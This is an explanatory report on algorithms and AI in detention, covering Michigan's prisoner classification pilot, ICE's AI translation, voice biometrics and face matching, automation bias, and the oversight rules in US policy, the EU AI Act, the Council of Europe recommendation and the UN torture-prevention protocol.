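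### What a security level decides in Michigan

Michigan holds about 32,000 prisoners and divides most of them among four security levels, numbered I, II, IV and V. The level affects prisoners' education as well as their movement and supervision. Classes on preventing violence are available at every level, but prisoners at lower levels may have more access to vocational training and higher education, according to WHMI's *New Prisoner Classification System Announced By MDOC*. A prisoner moved from Level II to Level IV could therefore lose a college course as well as some freedom of movement.

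The department currently updates the information behind these decisions on a schedule. The new system uses continuously updated data, so a review can happen whenever something changes. The department developed it with Recidiviz, a technology nonprofit that works in 19 states, and planned to test it at selected men's prisons before considering wider use.

Knutsson (2026) explains in *Is AI deciding who's dangerous in Michigan prisons?* that the system is a rules-based algorithm, and Recidiviz says it does not use AI to classify prisoners. Headlines about AI predicting prisoners' behaviour were therefore misleading. The system could still cause harm, as Robodebt did with even simpler software.

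The department wants to reduce violence. Assaults on its staff rose from 299 in 2024 to 355 in 2025, and assaults on prisoners from 481 to 527. Osborn's union believes a major cause is the state's practice of holding prisoners at lower security levels than their behaviour warrants. Michigan is also short of officers, and Corrections1 reports an "explosion" of overtime. Choosing the right prisoners to watch matters more when there are too few officers to watch everyone closely.

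Prisoners could benefit too. Recidiviz's *Dynamic Classification*, which describes the company's standard product, advertises software that finds people who may be ready for a lower security level or are close to qualifying for one. If Michigan's version works this way, a man who has behaved well since spring might be considered for a lower level before his next scheduled review.

The speed can also harm prisoners. If an officer wrongly records a man as having started a fight, a system that updates continuously could trigger a review before anyone has heard his side. Scheduled reviews leave more time to correct the entry, but if nobody corrects it before the review, the error may affect him until the next one.

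AI could still influence a prisoner's security level indirectly if notes written by AI became part of the classification data, even if the scoring software itself contained no AI. Recidiviz also makes AI tools that transcribe meetings and organise notes, and Inagaki (2026), in *How We Deploy AI, and Why We Do It Carefully*, acknowledges that a false statement in a note could put someone at the wrong custody level. The company at first limits its meeting tool to 20 meetings a week and has its own staff check every output. It raises the limit only when error rates are low enough, and goes back a stage if errors increase. This is a sensible way to introduce such a tool, though the only account of it comes from the company.

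### A 30 per cent improvement in what?

The department expects the new system to predict future violence about 30 per cent more accurately. Cartwright points out that its announcement did not explain how this figure was calculated, what information the system uses, whether staff can override the result, or how the department will check for bias.

The missing method matters because violence is rare. If a different prisoner had committed each of the 882 assaults in 2025, fewer than 3 per cent of prisoners would have been attackers. A tool that predicted no violence from anyone would then have been correct for more than 97 per cent of prisoners while identifying none of the attackers.

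Suppose instead that the 30 per cent refers to how many future attackers the system identifies. The table uses hypothetical figures in which 880 prisoners will attack someone next year and each tool puts 3,200 people in its high-risk group.

| | Old tool | New tool |
|---|---|---|
| Future attackers in the high-risk group | 300 | 390 |
| People in the group who will not attack anyone | 2,900 | 2,810 |
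| Share of the group who will not attack anyone | 91% | 88% |

In this example the new tool finds 90 more attackers, which could prevent much harm. But about seven in eight of the people it marks as dangerous would not have hurt anyone. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the department does to them. An extra conversation with a counsellor would be only a small burden on those 2,810 people, but a year at Level V would harm them seriously.

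Overall accuracy can also hide differences between groups. Michigan Public (2022) reported that the US Justice Department's tool for deciding who could earn early release from federal prison overestimated the risk posed by many Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners. That tool predicted behaviour after release, so Michigan's may not have the same faults, but they are a good reason to publish error rates by race.

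The levels themselves may also bias the data. Officers watch Level V prisoners more closely and so probably record more of their minor misconduct. If the software counts those records, placing prisoners at a high level could help produce the evidence for keeping them there.

New Mexico has been more open. The *New Mexico Corrections Department NMCD External Classification Validation Study* tested how well the state's tools predicted misconduct, and its researchers also observed classification and held five focus groups. Michigan could publish a similar study of its pilot. To be convincing, the study would need to compare the pilot prisons with similar ones that kept the old system. If the department picked its most violent prisons for the pilot after an unusually bad year, violence there would probably fall even without the new system.

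### Contesting a security level

According to the Michigan Administrative Code's *Section R. 791.4401* (current to September 2024), a committee appointed by the warden decides most security levels, and software does not have the final decision. The committee must choose the least restrictive level that meets the needs of safety, security and the prisoner's care. A prisoner who objects to a reclassification may file a grievance.

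That right may be of little use in practice. To challenge a score, a prisoner needs to know which records produced it and how much each one counted, and the department has not announced that it will tell him. New data may also have changed the score by the time someone considers the grievance. A prisoner whom the committee keeps at Level IV because of a high score is worse off, because on a literal reading of the rule he has not been reclassified and so has nothing to object to.

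The rule also states that a security level is not a punishment, but it will feel like one to a prisoner who has lost his place in a training course.

The number of available beds may also influence decisions. The Michigan Department of Corrections' *MDOC adding hundreds of new high security beds to increase prison safety* (2026) describes 870 new high-security beds, more than half of them in existing units that the department is converting. If the department has too few beds at a prisoner's proper level, it will be tempted to place him at another, and empty Level IV beds create pressure to fill them. An article in Inquest, drawing on a report by 17 researchers and activists, argues that AI too often expands prison systems under the guise of scientific rigour. Michigan announced the beds before the pilot, so the software did not cause the expansion, but the department could use its scores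 to justify it.

### Who orders, who checks and who answers

| | PROTECT | Michigan's classification system |
|---|---|---|
| Who orders | An officer in the control centre | A committee that the warden appoints |
| Who checks | The prison service, after the trial | The department, during the pilot |
| Who answers | The officer and the prison service | The committee and the department; Recidiviz's share is unclear |

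Neither department has announced an independent review. In Singapore, authority over the spray is clear, because the prison service says officers make every decision to use force. It is less clear who would be responsible if the robot ran into a prisoner while driving itself, since the officer watching the video would not be steering it and the engineers would not be there.

In Michigan, responsibility for a wrong classification could easily be spread among several parties. The committee could say that it relied on the score, Recidiviz that it built what the department asked for, and the department that the committee made the decision.

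On the five-level scale, the system recommends, but it would in effect decide if the committee never disagreed with the score. Recidiviz's standard product records each time staff override a result, so Michigan could publish its override rate if its version does the same. A low rate could mean either that the scores were good or that nobody was checking them. To find out which, the department could have a second committee classify a random sample of prisoners without seeing the scores and compare the results.

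## AI in US immigration detention and the claim that a human decides

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) describes many of its AI tools as aids to a person who makes the decision, much as Michigan describes its classification software. DHS argues that the strictest federal safeguards therefore do not legally apply to these tools. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which is part of DHS, was holding roughly 60,000 people in June 2026. None of ICE's known AI tools locks doors or orders arrests, but some help officers find and identify the people they arrest.

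### AI that talks to detainees

On 15 June 2026 ICE published new standards for the companies and jails that hold people for it. The standards allow facilities to use AI, including machine translation and generative AI, for "noncritical communication". According to an Associated Press story in Newsday, this can include exchanging information at intake, talking to detainees in housing units and responding to grievances.

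ICE said it wanted to "reduce the burden on our detention operators" and move towards the more relaxed standards that the US Marshals Service uses for federal prisoners awaiting trial in jails. It had consulted the operators. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE published revised National Detention Standards that strip employment rights of detainees* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that GEO Group, a large detention contractor, had requested some of the revisions, though these concerned detainees' rights as workers, not AI.

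Before ICE changed its standards, facilities had to use bilingual staff or professional language services when needed, according to an ICE fact sheet (2025). ICE's 2025 standards required interpretation and translation in all aspects of detention, including disciplinary proceedings. Homer Venters, a prison health care expert, told the Associated Press that the new standards drop requirements for in-person or telephone interpreters. ICE replied that contractors must still provide interpretation and translation at no cost to detainees.

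Translation software could help detainees who don't speak English. Some people at Brook House did not complain because they lacked English, and a man with chest pain at three in the morning is better off with imperfect software than with an officer who cannot understand him. But nobody can tell whether a message is noncritical until someone has understood it. Venters pointed out that grievances often contain urgent information, such as a patient being denied lifesaving care. If software drops the "not" from "I have not had my insulin", an emergency becomes a routine remark, and neither the detainee nor the officer will notice the error.

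Answering a grievance also gives AI a larger role than translating one does. If a chatbot's reply closes the complaint, the chatbot has in effect decided it, and deciding is the fourth level on the five-level scale of AI functions.

### Voice profiles from recorded calls

In autumn 2026 ICE asked companies what they could offer for an "Integrated SI-Powered Detention Communications and Video Intelligence Suite". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. *ICE seeks voice biometrics to identify detainees, outside callers* (Kimery, 2026) reports that the system would combine voice recognition, video analysis and detention records to identify speakers and reconstruct what detainees had been doing.

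This was a request for information, which does not commit ICE to buying anything. On 27 October ICE published 133 answers to companies' questions. *ICE Plans AI Spy Tools Targeting Detainees* (Manríquez, 2026) reports that the software would build voice profiles from calls ICE had already recorded, including profiles of people outside detention who answered the phone. ICE had not decided how long it would keep the profiles.

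A tool that can reconstruct a detainee's day could help investigate an assault by staff, provided someone independent of ICE can use it. But detainees who know software is analysing their calls may be less willing to tell relatives about abuse. Even if the software named the wrong speaker in only 1 per cent of two million calls, it would attribute 20,000 conversations to people who were not on the line.

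### What the high-impact label requires

The strictest safeguards for federal AI come from the Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo to government agencies. Its stated aim is to speed up AI use by removing bureaucratic barriers while keeping protections for civil rights and privacy. It defines an AI system as "high-impact" when its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety.

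Agencies must test a high-impact system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it and train the people who operate it. People it affects must be able to get a timely human review and, where appropriate, an appeal. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the impact assessment. A particular official must also sign to accept the risk, which helps prevent responsibility from being diffused.

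The exemptions are wide. Small, short pilots are mostly exempt. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", though the agency must normally publish a summary of the waiver. The memo also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so it would probably not have covered Robodebt's income averaging.

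DHS publishes an inventory of its AI every year. In the January edition, FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) counted 51 active uses that DHS classified as high-impact. Another 46 were in categories presumed high-impact under the memo, such as many law enforcement uses, but DHS had decided that they did not meet the definition.

The table also draws on FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), which covers the July update, and Froude's *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (2026).

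| Tool | What it does | DHS classification |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile Fortify | Compares a person's face or fingerprints with agency records | High-impact |
| Real-time translation | Translates immigration interviews | High-impact |
| Hurricane Score | Rated from one to five the risk that someone living in the community would abscond | High-impact; retired by July 2026 |
| License plate analysis | Captures and analyses vehicle number plates | High-impact; moved back to pilot status |
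| ELITE | Extracts information from records such as warrants | Presumed high-impact, then ruled out |
| Autonomous Surveillance Tower | Alerts border agents to people and vehicles | Not high-impact |

ICE treats its own translation software as high-impact when officers use it in interviews, but its detention standards let contractors treat some communication at intake as noncritical. The memo covers AI used "by or on behalf of" an agency, so it arguably covers a contractor's software too.

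Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the safeguards in place or stop using the system. In January ICE officers were already using Mobile Fortify, although ICE had not finished its impact assessment or created an appeal process. The department did not publish its updated inventory until July. It filled in most of the missing information but deleted what it had previously reported about safeguards for the licence plate tool. It also did not explain why the tool, which had entered operation in September 2025, was a pilot again.

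### The argument that a person decides

DHS usually justifies an exemption by saying that the tool supports a decision someone else makes. It says that ELITE, supplied by the software company Palantir, is not high-impact because its outputs are "limited to normalized address data". By this account, the software puts addresses into a standard format and officers decide what to do with them.

It is sensible to require full impact assessments for only some tools. Officials use spellcheckers and search engines when making serious decisions, and assessing each one fully would waste time that reviewers could spend on face recognition.

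Human review alone does not exempt a tool from being classified as high-impact. The memo allows an agency to classify a system that way whether or not a human oversees the decision. It also refers to "a" principal basis, so an officer's judgment and a computer's output can both qualify. If ELITE produces the address officers go to, its output is a large part of why they go there, and a wrong address could send them to another family.

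Froude makes a similar argument about the surveillance tower. DHS says the system only reports the presence of something it was trained to detect. But agents cannot watch the whole border, so the tower's alerts largely determine where they go. Reviewing an alert also doesn't show an agent what the tower failed to report.

Mobile Fortify is in the category, so Froude goes too far in suggesting that DHS has kept all its immigration enforcement tools out of it. Seeing an AI output influences people, but some reviewers catch many more errors than others. Froude's broader claim that people cannot judge an output independently once they have seen it is therefore also too strong.

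### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it, or to overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. Ward staff who waited for an Oxevision alert instead of checking a patient risked the second error.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) measured the first kind in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans, and showed them a category that an AI system had supposedly suggested. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

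| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped a great deal, but even the most experienced doctors got more than half of the scans wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The doctors were trained to read these scans and had each one in front of them.

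Face recognition is closer to ICE's work. White and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on a system for detecting passport fraud. The software searched a large database and listed the photographs most similar to an applicant's, and a person then decided whether any showed the same face. Participants made errors on more than half of the adult faces. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students. Specialist facial examiners, who had much more training, scored 20 percentage points higher than either group.

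An officer using Mobile Fortify has an advantage over those passport staff because the person is present and can show documents or answer questions. But the officer may have much less time. A letter from Senator Markey's office describes a video in which an officer looks at a phone and asks a boy to verify his name. The senators had asked ICE for its policies on the app, but ICE had missed their deadline.

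DHS hired and trained ICE deportation officers too quickly after President Trump returned to office in 2025, according to an internal watchdog's report described in AP's *Trump's ICE hiring surge came with cuts to officer training, watchdog finds* (2026). If these new officers resemble the inexperienced radiologists, they are the reviewers least likely to notice a wrong match.

The best evidence that human review can work comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Software gave each report a risk score to help staff decide whether to investigate the family, but a technical fault made some scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

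Those staff had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so they had evidence that did not come from the score, and they had the authority to disagree with it. An ICE officer who can compare an address with a recent lease is in a similar position, but an officer who sees only the address on the screen is not really reviewing it, because they have nothing to check it against.

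In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems. He proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and that the public then review the plan.

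Under Green's proposal, DHS would have to test its reviewers before relying on them. DHS's current argument is circular, because the department uses human review to exempt a tool from the tests that could show whether the review works. It could run an exercise in which officers receive some matches known to be wrong, and publish the share they catch.

### The moral crumple zone

When a reviewed system fails, the reviewer is the obvious person to blame. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame for the failure of a system they barely controlled, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where much of the blame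 fell on the operators, although an indicator light had misled them about whether a valve was closed.

The description would fit an ICE officer who has a few seconds to check a match, little training and no idea how often the app is wrong. Having that officer review matches would give the department a reason to avoid safeguards and, later, someone to blame for the mistake.

It fits less well when the reviewer had time to check. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams after software matched his old driving licence photo to blurred footage of a robbery. *AI Use in the Criminal Justice and Immigration Systems Requires Strong Safeguards* (Bryant, 2026) recounts that Williams spent the night on the floor of a cell before an officer conceded that "the computer must have gotten it wrong". Williams says the police were supposed to treat the match only as a lead and look for other evidence, such as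 phone location data.

Police arrested Angela Lipps in Tennessee in July 2025 for bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited, after face recognition software identified her. She had proof that she was elsewhere, but she spent more than five months in jail before a judge dismissed the charges on Christmas Eve. Vagle (2026), in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, reports that the software's manufacturer said "independent corroboration by trained law enforcement professionals is required". The police admitted "a few errors", including relying on a partner agency's use of AI.

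The manufacturer could blame the police, and the police could partly blame another agency. But calling the investigators a crumple zone would excuse them too easily. Elish's idea applies to people who are unfairly blamed for something they had little control over, whereas the investigators had months to check where Lipps had been and did not do so.

### What remains of the watchdogs

A detainee harmed by a bad decision, whether software or an officer made it, needs someone outside the chain of command to complain to. DHS used to have two internal offices for this. The Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties investigated alleged violations across the department. The Office of the Immigration Detention Ombudsman took complaints from detainees and inspected detention facilities.

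In March 2025 DHS moved to cut nearly all the staff of both offices, and of a third office that helped people with immigration applications. A spokeswoman said the offices obstructed immigration enforcement by adding bureaucratic hurdles and acted as adversaries within the department. Any office that investigates complaints will slow some operations, so this was a weak reason for removing almost all the people who did that work. Congress had created both detention watchdogs by law, but that did not protect their staff.

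By October 2026 DHS had closed the detention ombudsman's office and reduced the civil rights office, according to *Miller set the arrest target, a former GEO executive took over ICE* (2026) from YAC News, a small outlet. YAC News also reports that DHS had stopped reviewing deaths after release.

The other checks have weakened too. CBS News' *More than a dozen immigration detention facilities have gone over a year* found that ICE now inspects detention facilities every year or every other year instead of twice a year, and that more than a dozen had gone over a year without an inspection. Frequent inspections do not guarantee safe conditions, as Muckamore showed, and POGO's *Inside ICE’s Broken System for Inspecting Detention Facilities* describes ICE facilities that received excellent grades despite deadly conditions. Romo's *The system meant to protect ICE detainees has collapsed* (2026)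 reports that an NPR review found the detainee grievance system "barely operational". AI could speed up replies to grievances, but a faster reply would not by itself get a detainee medical care.

The department still has an inspector general, who can investigate but does not have to take up a particular request. In April 2026, 36 members of Congress asked him to examine errors in the online system that relatives and lawyers use to find detainees. He replied almost five months later that the request raised important questions, but he did not commit to an investigation. Senator Warren's office (2026) repeated the request in a letter of 22 November, after reports that ICE had since removed people with final deportation orders from the system. A lawyer who cannot find a client will struggle to challenge the face match that led to the arrest.

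Members of Congress can visit detention centres, but a May memo from ICE (2026) objects to open-ended requests to meet detainees. ICE argues that no law requires it to arrange such meetings, that doing so would make an executive agency do Congress's work, and that detainees can contact congressional offices directly. The last argument is weak for detainees who speak little English or fear retaliation.

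## Rules for AI in prisons and for inspecting places of detention

The Optional Protocol to the UN Convention against Torture obliges the countries that have joined it to let independent monitors into places of detention. The United States has never joined, and governments adopted the protocol in 2002, long before prisons used AI. In 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries, adopted a recommendation on AI in prisons, but no country has to follow it. The European Union's AI Act is binding on EU members, but its main duties for AI in custody do not apply until December 2027.

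### The Council of Europe's recommendation

The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2024)5* (2024) contains 30 rules for prison and probation services and the companies that supply them. It asks governments to "be guided" by the rules, so a prisoner could not go to court just because a prison had broken one.

Under rule 20, which matters most for coercion, staff may use risk assessments only to manage risk, and appropriate professionals, not software, should make the decisions that follow. Under rule 18, software may manage files and send alerts when someone breaks a condition, but professionals keep final responsibility. On the five-level scale of AI functions, these rules allow systems that summarise, watch and recommend, but not systems that make decisions based on a risk score.

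Prisons should use AI only if it is strictly necessary, and in the way that interferes least with human rights. If this test is applied seriously, a prison that could prevent fights by putting another officer in the yard would struggle to show that a robot was strictly necessary. A draft of the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to Recommendation CM/Rec(2024)XX* (2024) adds that a staff shortage is not a good enough reason to replace human contact with a machine, although staff shortages are one of the main reasons prisons want such machines.

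Rule 15 forbids any use of AI that intentionally causes physical or mental suffering. Pepper spray works by causing pain, so on a literal reading the rule would ban a robot like Singapore's PROTECT, even though an officer triggers its spray. The drafters may have meant to forbid only cruelty, since European prison rules let officers use force as a last resort. The draft explanatory report is clearer about devices that remotely immobilise people on probation. It advises governments not to authorise them at all and calls for an absolute ban on automating their use.

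Rule 6 calls for human review and an effective way to complain when a decision based on AI affects someone's rights. The draft report extends this to decisions that AI only informed, and calls on authorities to tell people what part the AI played. It also rejects commercial secrecy as a reason to refuse public scrutiny. These rules would help a prisoner who wanted to know why software had scored him as dangerous. But authorities may limit both review and disclosure where they have overriding legitimate grounds, and a prison can nearly always cite security.

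Several rules protect contact between staff and prisoners, which the recommendation treats as essential to rehabilitation. The draft report suggests that automation could relieve officers of repetitive tasks such as opening and closing doors, leaving them more time to talk to people. That would be an improvement if the officers stayed on the wing. But an officer who opens a door also sees whether the prisoner is bruised or has stopped eating. If managers cut the staff hours that automation saves, prisoners would lose both the conversation with officers and this routine check on their welfare.

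The Council of Europe's draft report is stricter about cameras than the English hospitals that use Oxevision. It opposes AI surveillance of ordinary cells except where there is an acute danger of self-harm or violence. It also says that consent is not, in principle, a proper legal basis for processing prisoners' data, because the prison has so much power over them. The same reasoning applies to a locked ward, but the recommendation covers only prisons and probation. Although the United Kingdom belongs to the Council of Europe, the rules therefore don't cover an immigration centre like Brook House or a hospital like Muckamore.

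There are few signs that the recommendation is being used. At a January 2025 webinar, described in EuroPris' *The Implementation of the Council of Europe Recommendations*, panellists acknowledged that experts had largely written it and that they still wanted comments from the public. They advised prison services to start by drafting their own AI policy. Latvia's government published a translation of the recommendation in August 2025. Penal Reform International warned in *Global Prison Trends 2026* (2026) that prison technology, including AI and robotics, was spreading faster than the safeguards for it. Rule 28 of the recommendation calls for regular evaluation by independent experts, but no prison service appears to have published one carried out under the rule.

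### What the EU AI Act covers in custody

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI and labels others "high-risk". Suppliers of high-risk systems must test them, build in record-keeping and make human oversight possible. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in law enforcement and migration, among other fields. Law enforcement includes carrying out criminal penalties, so it covers prisons.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026, give examples of what the Commission thinks belongs on the list. The table combines some of these examples with the text of the Act.

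| Use of AI | Treatment under the Act |
|---|---|
| Predicting whether a prisoner will reoffend | High-risk |
| Helping probation officers assess someone for parole | High-risk |
| Rating the security risk posed by a migrant | High-risk |
| Helping officials decide an asylum claim | High-risk |
| Inferring a prisoner's emotions | Generally high-risk |
| Inferring an officer's emotions at work | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons |
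| Sorting records into a case file for an officer | Exempt as a preparatory task |
| Detecting a fighting stance without identifying anyone | Apparently not high-risk as law enforcement |

Some of the bans protect people outside prison better than those inside. The Act bans predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or an assessment of their personality. The ban does not apply if the assessment also rests on verifiable facts linking the person to a crime. The European Commission thinks a conviction or detention on suspicion of an offence is enough. A prison may therefore use socio-economic data to help predict whether a man awaiting trial will reoffend, even though no court has found that he offended.

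With some exceptions, the Act bans police from using live face recognition in places open to the public. The ban does not cover prisons, because the Act's preamble states that they are not such places. There is a reasonable case for treating prisons differently, since staff have to know who is inside, but prisoners cannot avoid the cameras.

Other uses that could do serious harm are not classed as high-risk. PROTECT with software to spot fights would probably not be high-risk as a law enforcement system, even though the machine also carries the spray. Annex III covers decisions about who may enter a country, but does not specifically mention segregation inside an immigration centre. In health care it lists eligibility for services and the sorting of emergency patients, but not restraint or seclusion. Some ward monitoring software may be high-risk as a medical device, but an agent that recommended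 secluding a patient might not be covered by Annex III or count as a medical device.

The Commission's exemption for preparing case files makes sense for a tool that sorts every record by date, but less sense for an agent that chooses which records to include, because an officer cannot weigh a document that the agent left out.

Like the US government's memo on AI, the Act leaves out software that only carries out rules people wrote, so it would probably not cover Robodebt either, even though Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to reclaim benefits. Michigan's classification system might fall outside it too. Other European law fills part of this gap. For example, a 2016 directive on police and criminal justice data bars fully automated decisions with serious adverse effects, unless a law authorises them and gives people at least the right to human intervention.

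The Act has no separate high-risk category for AI agents and classifies a system mainly by the purpose its supplier intended. A general office agent is not high-risk when a prison uses it to draft letters. If the prison starts using it to predict which prisoners will attack someone, the prison takes on the supplier's legal duties. The rule is sensible, but a prison's use of an agent can shift to such work one request at a time, without anyone deciding to change the agent's purpose.

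### What human oversight has to include

Article 14 of the Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

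Article 14 requires more than having a person approve each output. But it sets no minimum for the share of errors an overseer must catch or the time they must have to review an output. The radiologists who followed wrong suggestions in the mammography experiment were competent and had the authority to disagree. A prison could satisfy much of the article with good training slides and a working override button, even if staff never used the button.

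A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as searching a database for a face. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can drop this requirement for law enforcement and migration where lawmakers consider it disproportionate, even though a false match is most likely to lead to detention in those fields.

Stopping a system safely is also harder in custody than in an office. If an officer halts an agent that controls cell doors, the doors have to end up either locked or unlocked, and the prison has to decide which before it installs the agent. People locked in their cells could die in a fire, but unlocking the doors could let a violent prisoner reach someone he has threatened.

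Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July because technical standards were late and many countries had not set up the authorities to enforce the duties.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI that makes sexual images without consent or child abuse material |
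| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses in Annex III, including law enforcement and migration |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for AI that is high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems that public authorities already use |

Because of the last date, a prison service that installs a reoffending tool in November 2027 can use it for more than two and a half years before Article 14 applies, as long as nobody significantly changes the design. It can also install more copies of the same model during that time. The delay gives suppliers time to comply properly, but it also gives prison services a reason to buy early and leave known faults in the design unfixed.

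### Monitors with a right to enter

The Optional Protocol has been in force since 2006. Each country that joins must set up or designate a *national preventive mechanism*, an independent body that regularly visits prisons, police stations, immigration centres, locked wards and other places where the authorities hold people. A UN subcommittee also visits these places.

National monitors may choose which places to visit and whom to interview, and may speak to people without a witness. They are entitled to all information about how an institution treats the people it holds. The Association for the Prevention of Torture's *Yes, Torture Prevention Works* (2016) describes a power to visit at any time. Monitors can only recommend changes, but the authorities must examine and discuss the recommendations. Nobody may punish a person for giving monitors information.

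The UN's Nelson Mandela Rules, non-binding minimum standards for prisons that governments revised in 2015, call for outside inspectors who can visit unannounced and interview prisoners in confidence. They also call for a secure audit trail for prisoners' files, so that no one can alter a record without leaving a trace.

They define solitary confinement as holding someone for 22 hours or more a day without "meaningful human contact", which could become important for AI. Suppose software unlocks a man's door for an hour's exercise, a machine delivers his meals and a chatbot answers his requests. He could be in solitary confinement without anyone having ordered it, and a prison that counted the chatbot's messages as contact would not notice. The Council of Europe's draft report mentions an American proposal to give isolated prisoners AI companions, and warns that these might make solitary confinement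 seem more acceptable.

Britain has had national monitors under the protocol since 2009. It gave the job to existing bodies, including HM Inspectorate of Prisons, the Independent Monitoring Boards and RQIA. These bodies missed the abuse at Brook House and Muckamore, so the protocol's powers are not enough by themselves.

### Inspecting a decision made by software

A monitor who wants to know why officers segregated a man can read the segregation form and question the officer who signed it. If the officer relied on a risk score, the form may contain only the number. The monitor's right to all information about the man's treatment would then have to cover the data behind the score, the version of the software in use that day, its settings, and any instructions the prison gave it. For an AI agent, the right should also cover each action the agent took and each request it received.

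*Artificial Intelligence in Probation* (McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Hertfordshire police tried using language models to write witness statements, they had to disclose every version. Using the models saved work for the officers taking statements but added work for disclosure staff and prosecutors. A monitor reading an agent's report of a violent incident would also have reason to ask for earlier versions, because an officer may have deleted the most important sentence.

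Reading individual files is also a poor way to find a fault in software. Suppose an update wrongly causes 3 per cent of a prison's segregation decisions. An inspector who reads 30 files at random has about a 60 per cent chance of seeing at least one of these cases, and a single case would look like an ordinary mistake. With a copy of the whole database, the inspector could compare decisions before and after the update. Rerunning old cases through the software with one fact changed, such as a prisoner's nationality, would help still more.

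Much of this material may be on a supplier's servers, perhaps in another country. The protocol gives monitors a right to enter places of detention, but that doesn't include a software company's office. Prison services should therefore write monitors' access to the material into the contract when they buy the system. Monitors will also need staff who can understand the material, and the protocol already requires governments to ensure that monitors have the necessary expertise and resources.

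AI surveillance could undermine private interviews too. If a prison's software tracks everyone's location, it will record that a certain prisoner spent 40 minutes in a room with an inspector. An officer who wants to know who complained can check the log. Turning off the microphone would not prevent this, so the prison would have to keep inspectors' visits out of the tracking data or hide those records from its staff.

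The AI Act lets rights bodies get documents that the Act requires, but since the July changes they have to request them from the authority that enforces the Act, which must obtain them from the supplier or user if necessary. Rights bodies keep any direct powers they have under other laws, so a national monitor could still ask the prison directly. The Act also creates a register of high-risk systems, but the entries for law enforcement and migration are in a section closed to the public. A monitor may not know what to ask for if nobody has told them a system exists.

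Monitors do not seem to have published detailed guidance on inspecting AI. One of the closest published works is a paper by McClory-Tiarks and colleagues, which HM Inspectorate of Probation in England and Wales commissioned. The paper proposes a checklist that a service would have to complete before adopting an AI tool, with later reviews that could lead to the tool's withdrawal. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues are academics giving their own views, and they write about people under supervision in the community, where AI use is still limited and mostly administrative. Even so, one transcription tool had summarised more than 800,000 meetings in about eight months, and an inspector who did not check the tool's accuracy would have to take those summaries on trust.

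### Do these safeguards reduce torture?

The best evidence comes from a 2016 study by Richard Carver and Lisa Handley. With local researchers, they examined 16 countries from 1985 to 2014, including Turkey, Norway, Indonesia, Peru and the United Kingdom. They coded more than 60 preventive measures, separating what the law required from what happened in practice. They used official records, reports and interviews to score how common, widespread and severe torture was. Then they looked for correlations between the measures and the scores, accounting for democracy, armed conflict and economic development.

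| Group of measures | Association with less torture |
|---|---|
| Safeguards in detention, as practised | Strongest |
| Prosecuting torturers | Next strongest, with monitoring |
| Independent monitoring | Next strongest, with prosecution |
| Complaints bodies | None measurable |

The most important safeguards were avoiding secret detention and protecting people in the first hours and days after arrest. That meant telling a relative or friend about the arrest and giving the detainee access to a lawyer and an independent doctor. Prompt appearance before a judge also mattered. These safeguards quickly put the detainee in contact with someone from outside the police station, or at least let an outsider know where they are.

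The most effective national monitors could make unannounced visits, interview detainees in private and work without threats or sanctions. Complaints bodies were the weakest group, except where they could compel evidence, investigate thoroughly and refer cases to prosecutors. Where AI rules rely on complaints, a right to challenge a score may correct one prisoner's file, but this study gives little reason to expect it to stop widespread abuse.

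These are correlations, so they do not prove that the safeguards caused the decline. A government that has decided to stop torture will probably also let detainees call a lawyer. Torture also fell in all 16 countries, so anything else that became more common during those decades could appear to have reduced it. But a general trend would not easily explain why changes in police practice looked more effective than changes in the law, since it should have made both look about equally effective.

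The way torture is measured may also have made monitoring look less useful than it was. Good monitors find more of the torture that occurs in a country, so the country's score may worsen even while its prisons are improving.

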